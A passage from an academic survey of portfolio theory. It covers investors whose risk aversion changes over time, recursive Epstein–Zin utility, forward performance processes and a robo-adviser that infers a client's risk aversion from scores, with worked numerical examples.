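Resolute choice is more convincing for people with Allais preferences than for people whose risk aversion γ has changed. With Allais preferences, the later self departs from the plan only by ignoring risks already borne, and people can coherently decide not to ignore them. Lotito treats Machina's agent and McClennen's as much the same. When γ has changed, the later self considers the whole decision tree and still prefers a different choice. People may be resolute anyway. Hey and Panaccione (2011), in *Dynamic Decision Making*, found that most subjects in their experiment were.

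### Whose preferences should count

If neither the theorems nor the money pump settles whether an investor's earlier or later preferences should prevail, the reason they changed may matter. Pettigrew lists several candidates for the values that should guide a choice: those held when making it, those held when its effects are felt, those held for the longest time, or some mixture. An investor who cares about terminal wealth feels the effects on the planning date.

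Illness is the easiest case. Suppose γ rises because the investor now needs expensive care, which makes ending up with 74 much worse than before. The investor will probably still be ill on the planning date. The earlier self might have agreed to the change in advance, since a utility function that depends on health would have included it from the beginning. There is little reason to keep the old plan.

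Changes that follow experience are harder to judge. Someone who has lived through a crash may have learned how badly a loss affects them, and their earlier self, who lacked that knowledge, has reason to defer to the later one. Or they may have come to expect more crashes. In that case their probabilities have changed but γ may not have, and the question is whether the evidence supports the new probabilities.

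In a panic, an investor's risk aversion may be γ = 4 for only a few weeks. It was γ = 2 when the investor made the plan and will be γ = 2 when the money is spent, so only the preferences held at the moment of decision favor selling. Selling may be a mistake even by those preferences. With trading costs of 0.5%, cutting the stock share from 62.5% to 31.25% and later restoring it costs 0.31% of wealth. At γ = 4, the lower share is worth 0.78% of wealth a year to the investor, so the panic must last 146 days for the benefit to cover the trading costs.

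A panic may feel like a lasting rise in risk aversion. If γ has risen permanently, a rule to wait three months before selling would cost the investor about 0.20% of wealth. If the panic passes within a month, the rule saves about 0.25%, still measured with γ = 4. The rule is worthwhile if at least 44% of such rises are brief panics. Unlike McClennen's resolution, it can be justified to the later self by that self's own preferences.

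Gradual changes in preference are the hardest to classify as rational or irrational. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity after he retires, although he knows that by then he will prefer to leave the money to his children. His current values conflict with those he will have when the money is paid, and neither set is mistaken. An investor who grows more cautious with age is in the same position.

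Pettigrew himself proposes choosing by a weighted average of the utilities of past, present and future selves, which requires a common scale for those utilities. He examines a rule that gives each self's worst outcome the value 0 and its best outcome the value 1. In the money pump example, the outcomes range from 74 to 159. Both selves then value the gamble at 0.5, but the self with γ = 2 values the sure 100 at 0.486 and the self with γ = 4 values it at 0.661. The average favors buying and keeping the gamble only if the earlier self, with γ = 2, has more than 92% of the weight. Comparing certainty equivalents instead gives a threshold of 91%. Pettigrew leaves open how his method should deal with changing attitudes to risk.

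## Recursive utility and risk aversion that varies with date, 1978 to 2026

Pettigrew's weighted average requires putting the utilities of an investor's different selves on a common scale. Recursive utility avoids this step because the earlier self adopts the later self's valuation. The investor works out what each situation that could arise tomorrow would be worth to tomorrow's self, then converts this uncertain value into a certainty equivalent for today. The first plan therefore already accounts for any rise in risk aversion that the investor expects.

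### Today's value from tomorrow's value

Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for a person who cares when an uncertainty resolves as well as what it may pay. No single utility function over payoffs can describe such a person. Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, extended the approach to an endless future. The version that economists use most is

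V_t = [(1 − β)·C_t^(1−ρ) + β·m_t^(1−ρ)]^(1/(1−ρ)), with m_t = (E_t[V_(t+1)^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ)).

C_t is consumption at date t, β is the weight on the future, and m_t is the certainty equivalent of tomorrow's value. ρ measures the dislike of uneven consumption over time, and γ measures the dislike of risk. When γ = ρ, the formula reduces to standard discounted power utility, which uses one number for both.

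Suppose a person consumes 100 today, tomorrow's value is equally likely to be 160 or 75, β is one half and ρ is 1. Today's value is then the geometric mean of 100 and m, the certainty equivalent of tomorrow's value. With γ = 2, m is 102.1 and today's value is 101.1. With γ = 4, m is 91.5 and today's value is 95.6. If tomorrow's value were certain, γ would make no difference. *Risk Aversion and Intertemporal Substitution in the Capital Asset Pricing Model* finds a symmetry between γ and ρ. According to its abstract, γ = 1 makes the portfolio myopic, while ρ = 1 makes saving independent of future prospects.

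Duffie and Epstein (1992), in *Stochastic Differential Utility*, define time-consistent preferences by comparing two plans that are identical up to some date. If the investor will prefer the rest of one plan when that date arrives, they must also prefer that plan today. Recursive utility has this property because an improvement at one node tomorrow raises V_(t+1) there and leaves it unchanged elsewhere, which raises m_t and therefore V_t.

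This is the argument of the two-year tree in the first section, without expected utility's requirement that the later self's expectations average back to the earlier self's. It is enough that today's value rises with tomorrow's value at every node and that both selves define tomorrow's value the same way. The argument does not require today's γ to equal tomorrow's. *Exotic Preferences for Macroeconomists* (Backus, Routledge and Zin, 2004) describes preferences that start from one such recursion as dynamically consistent by construction.

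### A different γ at each date

For an investor who cares only about terminal wealth X_T, consumption drops out and the recursion becomes

V_T = X_T, and V_t = (E_t[V_(t+1)^(1−γ_t)])^(1/(1−γ_t)) at earlier dates.

The investor applies γ_t only to the risk that resolves between t and t + 1. V_(t+1) already accounts for later risks, evaluated with the later γs.

Take the two-year tree again, with γ = 2 in year one and γ = 4 in year two. With γ = 4 the best share for year two is 33.0%, which makes each unit of wealth at the start of that year worth 1.0281. This number is the same after a rise and after a fall, so it does not affect the choice in year one. The investor holds 66.9% in year one, the myopic share for γ = 2. The same investor would value a plan that kept 66.9% for both years as follows:

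| Stock share in year one, then year two | Certainty equivalent with γ = 2 applied to final wealth | Value by the recursion, γ = 2 and then 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 66.9%, then 66.9% | 107.42 | 105.74 |
| 66.9%, then 33.0% | 106.99 | 106.56 |

With continuous trading and constant investment opportunities, the investor likewise holds 62.5% while γ is 2 and 31.25% once γ rises to 4. Over ten years, with five years at each level, an initial 100 is worth 137.3.

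Like the recursive investor, the naive and sophisticated Strotz-type planners both held 66.9% and then 33.0% when γ rose after year one, but their first selves disagree with the sale. The sophisticated planner would pay up to 0.40 out of the initial 100 for a contract that forbade it. The recursive investor would pay nothing, because even the first self thinks the sale is right.

The trades differ if γ rises only after the stock falls. The recursive investor then holds 65.8% in year one, compared with 66.4% for the sophisticated planner and 66.9% for the naive one. A unit of wealth is worth 1.0365 after a rise but 1.0281 after a fall, when the investor will be too cautious to earn much from the stock. The recursive investor has a hedging demand against this future caution and holds less stock in year one, which moves some wealth to the branch where it will grow more slowly.

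The money pump does not work on this investor. If the gamble on 159 or 74 resolves only after γ has risen to 4, the investor values it at 90.3 from the start and keeps the sure 100.

### What the first self gives up

The table also shows the drawback of this consistency. A first self who judged final wealth by γ = 2 would choose to keep 66.9% throughout, but the recursion ranks the two plans in the opposite order. The recursion therefore does not describe the preferences of someone who is relaxed about risk today and wants the whole investment managed accordingly.

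Each self could instead value the entire final payoff directly with its own γ_t, as (E_t[X_T^(1−γ_t)])^(1/(1−γ_t)). The selves would then disagree whenever γ changed. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) examines this case for exponential utility and finds that the valuations are consistent when the risk-aversion coefficient is constant.

Kupper and Schachermayer proved that if a consistent valuation depends only on the probability distribution of the final payoff and meets some regularity conditions, it must be the certainty equivalent under one fixed utility function. *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2016) summarises the result. If a sure extra unit of money also always raises the value by exactly one, the utility function must be exponential with a single constant α. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*,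 show that this already holds with just two periods. They attribute it to the very strong requirement that payoffs with the same distribution have the same value, even when their uncertainty resolves at different times. If the valuation may also depend on how information arrives, they find that consistent valuations are chains of one-step valuations, and the steps can differ from date to date.

An investor whose risk aversion γ changes with date cares when information arrives. Suppose a gamble pays 160 or 75 with equal probability at the end of year two, the investor cannot act on the outcome before then, and γ rises from 2 to 4 after year one. The gamble is worth 102.1 today if the investor learns the outcome at the end of year one, and 91.5 if they learn it a year later. They would give up as much as 10.4% of both payoffs to learn it sooner. An investor whose γ was about to fall from 4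 to 2 would pay to learn it later.

When a person consumes throughout the plan, the timing of news can matter even if γ never changes. Duffie and Epstein consider a series of coin tosses, each deciding consumption for one period, and compare revealing the results all at once with revealing them one at a time. Under discounted expected utility the person is indifferent, but under recursive utility they need not be. With the formula above, they prefer early news exactly when γ exceeds ρ. They use γ to evaluate later consumption while it is still risky, and ρ once the news is out and consumption only varies across periods.

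The share of consumption a person would give up for early information can be implausibly large. In *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014) used parameters from models that explain high stock returns by slow, persistent changes in consumption growth. With γ = 10 and ρ = 2/3, a person would give up about 30% of present and future consumption to have all risk resolved next month. This is a thought experiment, and they knew of no data on how strongly people prefer early news. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2022) have since measured this preference in an experiment. About 40% of subjects were indifferent to timing, and the others' preferences did not match the predictions.

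In *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) explain that standard models generally can't combine consistency, the separation of γ from ρ, and indifference to when uncertainty is resolved, although they sometimes can in a portfolio problem. They use an alternative in which the investor takes the certainty equivalent, as seen from today, of consumption at each future date and then discounts these amounts. With a constant γ and a constant ρ, this investor is consistent if and only if the certainty-equivalent return on the best portfolio is known in advance for every period, as it is in the running example. Otherwise, the investor disagrees with their later selves. For γ = 10, Kubler and colleagues estimate that the resulting welfare loss is surprisingly small when ρ is 2 or more, about 1% when ρ is between 1.33 and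 2, and about 4% when ρ is 0.67.

### Moving the planning date

Recursive utility deals with changes in γ better than with changes in the horizon. If γ is constant and the investor consumes nothing before T, raising both sides of the recursion to the power 1 − γ gives V_t^(1−γ) = E_t[V_(t+1)^(1−γ)]. Repeating this step up to date T gives

V_0^(1−γ) = E_0[X_T^(1−γ)],

which is ordinary expected utility of terminal wealth. Everything that holds for a moved date under expected utility therefore holds here too. The recursion starts from V_T = X_T, and an investor who extends T replaces that starting point, so the earlier holdings can again turn out wrong if the market price of risk varies randomly. A forward version of Epstein–Zin utility, which has no final date, is one response.

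When risk aversion depends on the time left until the planning date, moving that date can by itself make the earlier plan suboptimal. Suppose an investor grows more cautious as retirement approaches, with γ equal to 2 until five years before the planning date and 4 after that. The investor plans for year 10, cuts the stock share to 31.25% in year 5, and in year 10 decides to continue until year 20. Judged by the new schedule, which keeps γ at 2 until year 15, the investor held too little stock from year 5 to year 10, and this cost 1.9% of wealth. If γ depended on the investor's age instead, moving the date would cost nothing in this market.

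### Risk aversion that depends on age

Aase (2009), in *The investment horizon problem*, proposed age-dependent risk aversion to explain why advisers recommend, and people hold, a share of wealth in stocks that varies with the horizon. Expected utility allows this if risk aversion, γ, depends on the date when the investor will spend the money. The investor then values consumption at age 80, say, the same way at every earlier age, so the plan stays consistent.

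This portfolio differs from the recursive investor's. Money set aside for a date with γ = 2 has 62.5% in stock, and money set aside for a date with γ = 4 has 31.25%. An investor who has earmarked half of wealth for each holds 46.9% in stock today, whatever today's γ is, and that share falls as the investor spends the γ = 2 half. An investor who wants money on only one certain date uses only the γ for that date and keeps a constant share until then. But under the recursion, the share depends on today's γ even if the investor spends nothing until T.

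### Risk aversion that depends on distance

An investor's age on a given date is the same whenever she plans for it, but the time left until that date shrinks, so a risk two years away now will be one year away next year. Epstein and colleagues point out that recursive utility excludes a person who becomes less willing to bear a given risk as its resolution approaches. Andries, Eisenbach and Schmalz (2014), in *Horizon-Dependent Risk Aversion and the Timing and Pricing of Uncertainty*, model such a person, citing experiments in which many subjects were more cautious about near risks than distant ones. Their investor has risk aversion γ toward the risk that resolves in the next period and a lower risk aversion, γ̃, toward all later risks.

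With γ = 4 and γ̃ = 2 in the two-year tree, the first self wants to hold 33.0% in stock in year one and 66.9% in year two. When year two arrives, it is the near year, so the investor holds 33.0% again. The investor always intends to take more risk next year. The two selves calculate tomorrow's value differently, so the proof of consistency fails. They still agree about any sure stream of consumption, because they disagree only about risk.

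The value of a portfolio today depends on what the first self expects the next one to do. A naive investor expects to hold 66.9% in stock in year two and values the plan at 106.56. A sophisticated investor foresees holding 33.0%, values the plan at 106.14, and would pay up to 0.40 for a commitment to hold more stock. To solve the model, one must therefore specify how far the investor foresees later choices and whether the investor can commit to a plan. Andries and colleagues assume a sophisticated investor, whose choices form an equilibrium of a game between the selves. For the main results, they also assume that the investor trades every period and cannot commit.

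In the tree, the naive and sophisticated investors again hold the same share in year one, 33.0%. Andries and colleagues find a similar pattern in market prices. Falling risk aversion does not change the price of shocks to consumption or its growth, but it lowers the compensation investors demand for changes in volatility, because the two selves disagree more when there is more risk ahead. An investor who trades every period is always concerned with the next period's price, so this compensation does not simply fall with the distance of a payoff. It can fall with distance if investors commit to buying and holding, which Andries and colleagues suggest happens in recessions, when trading is difficult.

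The preference for early news also weakens. Hearing everything next month turns all distant risks into near ones, so the investor applies the higher γ to them instead of γ̃. With ρ = 1, γ = 10 and β close to 1, the investor wants early news only if γ̃ is above 5.5. In the example of the gamble on 160 or 75, someone with γ = 4 for next year and γ̃ = 2 for the year after values the gamble at 91.5 if the news comes in one year and 102.1 if it comes in two.

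### Separating risk from time under expected utility

Applying a risk-averse utility function to a measure of lifetime consumption separates γ from ρ without leaving expected utility. But the investment plan then depends on whether past consumption still counts. As an extreme case, suppose a person doesn't mind at all when they consume, has γ = 2 for lifetime consumption, and has already spent 50 out of 100. Ignoring interest, the original plan has them hold 62.5 in stock, because they still count the 50 they have spent toward lifetime consumption. If they count only future consumption, they apply γ = 2 to the remaining 50 and hold 31.25 in stock.

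Kihlstrom (2009), in *Risk aversion and the elasticity of substitution in general dynamic portfolio theory*, studies investors who look forward in this way. Their choices are not dynamically consistent, so Kihlstrom uses Strotz's consistent planning and interprets the solution as Peleg and Yaari's game between successive selves. In the resulting market equilibrium, the extra return on stock depends on both ρ and γ. Eden (2008), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion and Asset Prices*, also starts from expected utility of lifetime consumption, but uses preferences that lead to consistent plans. The past can then affect today's portfolio, though it has little effect in Eden's examples.

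## Utilities that move forward with the market, 2006 to 2026

Recursive utility works backward from a final date, so changing that date can still make the plan inconsistent. With forward utilities, the investor chooses a utility function for wealth today, and a rule extends it to later dates as the market develops. The calculation doesn't use a final date, so the problem of changing it doesn't arise.

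### A utility function that starts today

Musiela and Zariphopoulou (2008), in *Portfolio choice under dynamic investment performance criteria*, call such a family of functions a forward performance process. They first used the idea in 2003, in a market where the stock has only two possible returns each period. Henderson and Hobson (2006), in *Horizon-Unbiased Utility Functions*, arrived at nearly the same condition while studying when to sell an indivisible asset. Choulli, Stricker and Li (2007) also wanted to avoid a fixed horizon, and allowed it to be random.

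Let U_t(x) be the utility at date t of discounted wealth x. The family has to meet three conditions:

- At every date, U_t rises with wealth and is concave.
- Under every strategy, expected utility at a later date s is at most the utility now: E_t[U_s(X_s)] ≤ U_t(X_t).
- Under at least one strategy, the two are equal.

A strategy that gives equality is optimal for every date at once, because no other strategy has a higher expected U_s for any s.

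Ordinary expected utility has the same properties up to the planning date T. Merton's V, the highest expected utility the investor can still reach, stays constant on average under the best plan and never rises on average under any other. But V comes from a utility function for date T and is defined only up to T.

### Utility that falls as opportunities accumulate

The simplest forward utilities have the form U_t(x) = u(x, A_t), where A_t = ∫₀ᵗ λ_s² ds adds up the investment opportunities so far. In the running example, A_t grows by 0.0625 a year.

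Let H be the discounted amount of money in stock. Discounted wealth then changes by Hσ(λ dt + dB), and the expected change in u over a short time dt is

[λ² u_A + Hσλ u_x + ½H²σ² u_xx] dt,

where the subscripts denote derivatives. The bracket is largest when Hσ = −λ u_x/u_xx, and its value there is λ²[u_A − u_x²/(2u_xx)]. The conditions require this maximum to be zero, so that the best strategy keeps expected utility constant and every other strategy lowers it. This gives

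u_A = u_x²/(2u_xx).

Since u is concave, the right-hand side is negative, so the utility of a given discounted wealth falls as opportunities accumulate. This is why the case is called time-decreasing.

The three standard utility functions all have simple solutions:

| Utility today | Utility later | Stock held at wealth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ln x | ln x − A/2 | 125 |
| x^(1−γ)/(1−γ) | x^(1−γ)/(1−γ) · e^(−(1−γ)A/(2γ)) | 62.5 (γ = 2) |
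| −e^(−αx)/α | −e^(−αx + A/2)/α | 31.25 (α = 0.04) |

For logarithmic utility, u_x = 1/x and u_xx = −1/x², so the right-hand side of the equation is −½, which equals u_A. For exponential utility, both sides equal u/2. For power utility, both sides equal −x^(1−γ)/(2γ) times the exponential factor.

The best holding is

H = (μ − r)/σ² × (−u_x/u_xx).

This is Merton's formula with the risk tolerance of today's u in place of that of V. It contains no planning date and no hedging demand, even if λ varies randomly. The investor needs to know only the present values of λ and σ.

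With γ = 2 the utility function is U_t(x) = −e^(A/4)/x. After ten years A is 0.625, and the investor needs a discounted wealth of 116.9 to be as well off as with 100 today. This is 142.8 in year-ten money, the certainty equivalent of the best plan in the first section. An investor who kept everything in the bond still has a discounted wealth of 100, which gives the same utility in year ten as 85.5 gives today. Musiela and Zariphopoulou interpret the extra wealth as compensation for waiting. Over a short period it equals half the risk tolerance times the increase in A, or about 1.56 in the first year of the example.

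### When to sell an indivisible asset

Henderson and Hobson's problem shows why utility at different dates needs a rule of this kind. An investor owns one unit of an asset, such as a private business, and may sell it once, at a date τ of their choosing. The sale adds the asset's value Y to other wealth W. Before and after the sale, the investor also trades a bond and a stock, which can hedge only part of the asset's risk. A common approach is to maximise

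E[e^(−δτ) (W_τ + Y_τ)^(1−γ)/(1−γ)],

with a discount rate δ that the modeller picks.

Now take the asset away. The best expected utility for a date t is then e^((β−δ)t) times the utility of present wealth, where

β = (1 − γ)(r + λ²/(2γ)).

Unless δ equals β, this depends on t, so the investor prefers some dates to others even with nothing to sell, and that preference affects the decision about the asset. If γ is below 1, the investor prefers early dates when δ is above β and late dates when δ is below β. If γ is above 1, utility is negative and these preferences reverse.

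For γ = 2 in the running example, β is −3.56%. Suppose the investor has 80 in stocks and bonds and owns an asset worth 20 that grows at a riskless 1% a year. They should sell the asset at once, because it grows at only half the interest rate. But with δ = 0, selling today has a certainty equivalent of 100 and selling in ten years has one of 140.1, so waiting looks better. This comparison leaves out the growth of the 100 over those ten years, which would raise its certainty equivalent to 142.8. With δ = β, the two values are 100 and 98.1, so selling now looks better.

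Henderson and Hobson call a utility function horizon-unbiased if it creates no preference for one horizon over another. The first part of the discount rate β, (1 − γ)r, converts future money into present money. The rest compensates for the return that the investor gives up by holding the asset instead of selling it and investing the proceeds. Henderson and Hobson cite a model by Kadam and colleagues in which an arbitrary discount factor is the main influence on the decision to sell.

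If the investor has a final date T and a utility function for that date, the function V is automatically horizon-unbiased. Forward utilities matter when there is no final date, as in most models of when a firm should invest.

### Are these the investor's own preferences?

In all these formulas, later utility depends on λ, so critics can object that the theory fits preferences to the market instead of taking them from the investor. The objection is strongest when λ is random.

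In the earlier example of the exponential investor, λ is 0.25 for five years and then either 0.5 or 0.1. The forward investor with α = 0.04 makes exactly the same trades as the naive planner who first planned to year 5 and then continued to year 10. Those trades are optimal under the forward utility, but under a fixed utility function for year 10 they cost the planner 1.11 in initial certainty equivalent.

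Over the last five years, the forward investor's discounted wealth has to rise by A/(2α) for them to feel equally well off, which is 15.6 if opportunities were good and 0.6 if they were poor. The investor doesn't insure against poor opportunities because they are content with less in that case. Someone saving for a house, whose price doesn't depend on λ, would not accept that.

Henderson and Hobson reply that their function combines the investor's tastes with the value of investing well from the sale date onward, and is not meant as a direct statement of preferences. On that date the investor resumes ordinary investing rather than spending the money. The market affects the function only through the value of that later investing. This reply is convincing if the investor will use the money at some later date. It is less convincing for an endless horizon, where there is no underlying utility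 of final wealth for the function to refer to.

Musiela and Zariphopoulou (2009), in *Portfolio choice under space-time monotone performance criteria*, emphasise that u describes only the investor, while A_t is the same for everyone. They also propose finding u by asking the investor what average wealth they would like to have at future dates. The adviser then works back to the preferences that would produce it, much as traders fit a pricing model to market prices.

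In the running example, average discounted wealth under power utility grows at the yearly rate λ²/γ. An investor who wants an average of 150 in year ten therefore has a γ of about 3.0. This value depends on the adviser's estimate of λ. If λ were 0.2 instead of 0.25, the same target would imply a γ of about 1.9. The investor also can't choose just any path of averages, because only some paths correspond to a forward utility.

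### Utility functions that cannot be extended

The equation for u has a further difficulty, which Nadtochiy and Tehranchi's remark in the first section already suggested. Let I_t(m) be the wealth at which marginal utility at date t is m. As in Gollier and Zeckhauser's derivation, the investor's best wealth at t is I_t(κZ_t), where κ is today's marginal utility of wealth. Its cost is today's wealth, so

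I_0(κ) = E_Q[I_t(κZ_t)].

Today's function is thus an average of the later one. The classical investor starts from the later function and averages it, which always works, but a forward investor starts from today's function and has to undo the averaging, which is usually impossible.

If an investor has γ = 4 at wealth below 100 and γ = 2 above it, the jump in risk aversion puts a kink in I_0. Z_t can take a continuous range of values, and averaging over them smooths out every kink. No later function can therefore have this I_0 as its average, so the time-decreasing process cannot continue even for a day. Henderson and Hobson show that the equation becomes a heat equation running in the wrong direction, and that for most starting functions the solution breaks down after a finite time.

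Musiela and Zariphopoulou determine which functions work for all time. For an investor whose wealth stays positive, I_0(m) must be a sum or integral of terms m^(−1/γ) with positive weights. Such an investor behaves like several people with power utility who share one account. If 50 belongs to a person with γ = 2 and 50 to a person with γ = 4, the account holds 31.25 + 15.6 = 46.9 in stock. After a long rise in the stock, the first person owns more of the account, and the share held in stock drifts toward 62.5%. The investor's relative risk aversion therefore falls as wealth rises. Changing the horizon date never changes the plan.

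### Risk tolerance that follows the stock

Berton and colleagues looked for an exponential utility that keeps its form while its risk aversion α_t moves with the market. They assume that the investor's own trades do not affect α_t.

Let R_t = 1/α_t be the investor's risk tolerance, and suppose it changes by dR = Rβ dB^Q, so that it has no drift under the pricing measure. (This β has nothing to do with Henderson and Hobson's discount rate.) The best discounted wealth for date t is

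X_t = R_t(k_t − ln Z_t),

where the budget determines k_t at the start. Plans for all dates agree if this payoff, priced at any earlier date s, always costs X_s. For that, X must have no drift under Q. Since ln Z changes by ½λ² dt − λ dB^Q, the drift of X is

R(k′ − ½λ² + λβ),

where k′ is the rate of change of k_t. Setting it to zero gives

d(1/α) = (1/α)(λ/2 − a(t)/λ) dB^Q,

where a(t) = k′ can be any schedule fixed at the start that keeps the coefficient bounded. If λ² is known in advance, the choice a = λ²/2 gives a constant α, the case from the third section. If λ² is random, a constant α is impossible, but many other schedules remain. The full theorem also allows risk tolerance to drift under Q at a rate fixed in advance, with a more complicated β.

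The forward condition singles out one member of this family. The expected utility of the best plan for date t is −e^(−k_t)·R_0, and it is the same for every date only if k_t is constant. Then a = 0 and

d(1/α) = (λ/2)(1/α) dB^Q.

Under any other schedule, the plans are still consistent with each other, but the investor prefers some stopping dates to others, as in the problem of selling an asset.

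In the version that *Quantitative Finance* published in April 2026, Berton and colleagues made the stronger claim that a = 0 was the only way to make plans agree when λ is random, and that infinitely many other forward utilities failed this test. They withdrew both statements in their revision of November 2026. To construct the other forward utilities, they had let the drift of risk tolerance depend on the investor's optimal wealth, and had checked the forward condition only at that wealth. The condition can fail at the wealth produced by a different strategy, and only a = 0 satisfies it at every level of wealth. Every forward utility of this type therefore passes their test, but so do many utilities that are not forward utilities.

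In the example, under the rule with a = 0, risk tolerance rises by about 0.625% for every 1% by which the stock beats the bond. It also grows by 3.1% a year on average. Berton and colleagues suggest that the investor is gradually discovering their true risk aversion, of which α_t is the best current estimate. This interpretation requires λ to fade eventually, because with a constant λ, α_t tends to zero, which would mean that the investor's true risk aversion is zero.

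### The same utility today, four different portfolios

The rule also has a surprising effect on the portfolio. The investor holds

H = (μ − r)/σ² × (1/α + X/2)

in stock, which is 93.75 at a wealth of 100 and α = 0.04. The time-decreasing investor with the same utility function today holds 31.25. Risk tolerance will be higher after the stock has risen, and with exponential utility this makes an extra unit of money more valuable there. The investor buys more stock in order to have money in those outcomes.

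Musiela and Zariphopoulou offer two further ways to extend a utility function, by multiplying it by a random factor or by measuring wealth against a benchmark. Four extensions of the same starting function, −25e^(−0.04x), give these holdings:

| How utility evolves | Stock held at wealth 100 |
|---|---|
| Multiplied by Z_t, which turns actual probabilities into those of the pricing measure | 0 |
| Time-decreasing, with constant α | 31.25 |
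| Risk tolerance follows the stock, with a = 0 | 93.75 |
| Wealth divided by the value of the logarithmic investor's portfolio | 125 |

All four meet the conditions for a forward utility, so an investor's preferences today do not determine even today's portfolio. The investor must also specify how those preferences will respond to the market. Bensaid, Matoussi and Zariphopoulou (2026), in *Forward recursive aggregator systems and the forward Epstein–Zin recursive paradigm*, point out that this response is an input for forward utilities, whereas in the classical problem it is part of the solution.

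The extensions can be defended because an investor could be asked about the beliefs or goals they represent. Multiplying by Z_t is equivalent to believing that the stock will earn no more than the bond, and someone with that belief should hold no stock. Musiela and Zariphopoulou compare this investor to a derivatives trader, who wants to hedge rather than invest. Dividing by a benchmark suits a fund manager whose clients compare returns with an index.

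These two extensions also work for any concave starting function, including the one with a jump in risk aversion, because they make the accumulated term A zero. But the portfolio then doesn't depend on the investor's risk aversion. Investors with α = 0.04 and α = 0.4 both hold nothing in the first case and 125 in the last.

### Leaving the market at any date

Berton and colleagues argue informally that an investor with their forward utility never regrets the exit date. The same wealth process is optimal for every date and gives the same expected utility. Under technical assumptions, deciding when to exit along the way, for example after a large gain, gives no higher expected utility than fixing the date in advance.

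Henderson and Hobson's results for power utility show why those assumptions matter. With γ = 2, the utility of an investor who follows the best strategy has a constant expected value, yet with probability one it approaches zero, its upper limit, in the long run. A small chance of very bad outcomes keeps the average down. An investor who can wait as long as it takes could therefore stay invested until utility has risen from −1/100 to −1/200, which is certain to happen eventually and is as good as doubling today's wealth. In the running example, the wait would average 89 years. Any limit on the exit date, such as 40 years, removes the advantage. The same happens with Berton and colleagues' utility if λ is constant.

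### When the investor changes for other reasons

Forward utilities handle a change of horizon well, but not a change in risk aversion that the market did not cause. Suppose an investor has power utility with γ = 2 today and will have γ = 4 in five years. Someone with twice the money today can have twice the wealth in every outcome, so the highest expected utility under the later function is a power function of today's wealth, also with γ = 4. This remains true if a random factor multiplies the later function, so no forward utility can have γ = 2 today and γ = 4 in five years.

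Exponential risk aversion, α, can change, but only in the way that market movements determine. Under the rule with a = 0, α doubles within a year only if the stock falls by about 67% relative to the bond. An investor whose α doubles after an illness, or after a fall of only 20%, is no longer following the forward utility they began with.

One remedy is to ask the investor again from time to time. In the discrete-time version of the theory, the investor or adviser forecasts the market one period at a time. At the start of each period, they choose the utility function for its end so that the highest achievable expected utility equals the current utility. Mathematicians call these forward utilities predictable because each function is known at the start of its period, before the returns are.

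In the two-step tree with α = 0.04, the best discounted holding for year one is 32.6, and it multiplies expected utility, which is negative, by e^(−0.0316). The utility function for the end of year one is therefore −25e^(−0.04x + 0.0316). If the adviser then lowers the estimated chance of a rise in year two from 50% to 45%, the best holding becomes 19.8. The client need not answer new questions, and the first year's choice remains optimal.

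Pension funds have a similar need, since members join and retire on many dates and nobody knows all future contributions. Bensaid and colleagues mention pension fund management as an application of forward utilities. They consider a fixed horizon especially restrictive when income arrives at unpredictable dates.

### A robo-adviser that asks for scores

*PreFER* (Wang and Wong, 2026), short for predictable forward exploratory reward, uses predictable forward utilities for an automated adviser. People find it hard to state their own α, so the adviser describes an investment's possible gains and losses and their probabilities, and the client scores it. The client gives the score before the outcome, so hindsight cannot influence it.

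Suppose the adviser starts from α = 0.02 in the two-step tree. It recommends holding 65.1 in stock, with an even chance of gaining 16.0 or losing 9.6. This is too aggressive for a client with α = 0.04, whose best holding would gain 8.0 or lose 4.8. The adviser raises its estimate of α and tries again until the client is satisfied. It then carries the estimate forward and adjusts the portfolio to new forecasts until the next conversation.

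The adviser draws each recommendation at random from a probability distribution that peaks at the best holding for its current estimate of α. The client's own α defines another distribution of the same form, and Wang and Wong interpret the score as the probability that the client accepts the draw. Rejection sampling uses acceptance probabilities to turn draws from one distribution into draws from another. Wang and Wong reverse this method to infer the client's distribution from the score. A low score can mean that the recommendation is too risky or too cautious, so the client must also say which. With exponential utility and no errors in the answers, this identifies α exactly. If the answers contain errors, the probability that the client will accept the recommendation still approaches one as the conversations continue.

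These theorems apply to a client who has exponential utility and shares the adviser's view of the market. If that view is wrong, the adviser may learn α correctly and still choose a bad portfolio. The scores can also show that a client has become more cautious since the last conversation. The adviser then replaces the old utility function, and the client has the same reason to regret the earlier holdings and the same trading costs as any investor whose α has risen.

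### Investors who also consume

The forward utilities described so far depend only on wealth. Bensaid and colleagues combine them with recursive utility, which also depends on consumption and separates the dislike of risk (γ) from the dislike of uneven consumption over time (ρ). An investor with classical recursive utility fixes the horizon, a model of the market, and the way present consumption and future value combine at the start. Bensaid and colleagues argue that people revise all three, often after large market movements or losses.

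Their condition resembles the earlier one. Utility of wealth plus the accumulated value of consumption must not rise on average under any plan and must stay constant on average under the best plan. For Epstein–Zin preferences, utility of wealth is Φ_t·x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), and a second process, Ψ_t, multiplies the consumption term. The investor chooses Ψ, which may respond to news, and Φ then follows from an equation that they solve explicitly for constant opportunities and for the Heston model, in which volatility varies at random. Both γ and ρ stay constant, so the theory does not cover a rise in γ.

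An investor without a final date still has to decide how fast to spend. If opportunities and preferences for consumption stay constant, the share q of wealth that the investor consumes each year changes at the rate q(q − q*), where

q* = δ/ρ + (1 − 1/ρ)(r + λ²/(2γ))

and δ is the discount rate. With γ = 2, ρ = 1.5 and δ = 1%, q* is 1.85%. An investor who starts by consuming 1.85% of wealth can do so forever. One who starts at 2.5% consumes a growing share and runs out of money after 73 years, exactly like a classical investor who had planned for year 73. The starting value of Φ determines the initial share, so a date can enter the plan through preferences that never mention one.

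The investor can still move this date by changing Ψ. The forward condition links each moment only to the next, so changing Ψ in year 20 alters consumption from then on but does not make the consumption or portfolio of the first 20 years a mistake.

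## Planning against one's own later risk aversion, 2006 to 2026

A forward utility no longer applies when an investor's risk aversion changes for reasons unrelated to the market. Strotz's sophisticated planner takes such a change as given and, in a tree with yearly steps, works backward from the last decision. An investor who trades continuously has no last decision to start from, and no one precisely defined sophistication for that case until 2006.

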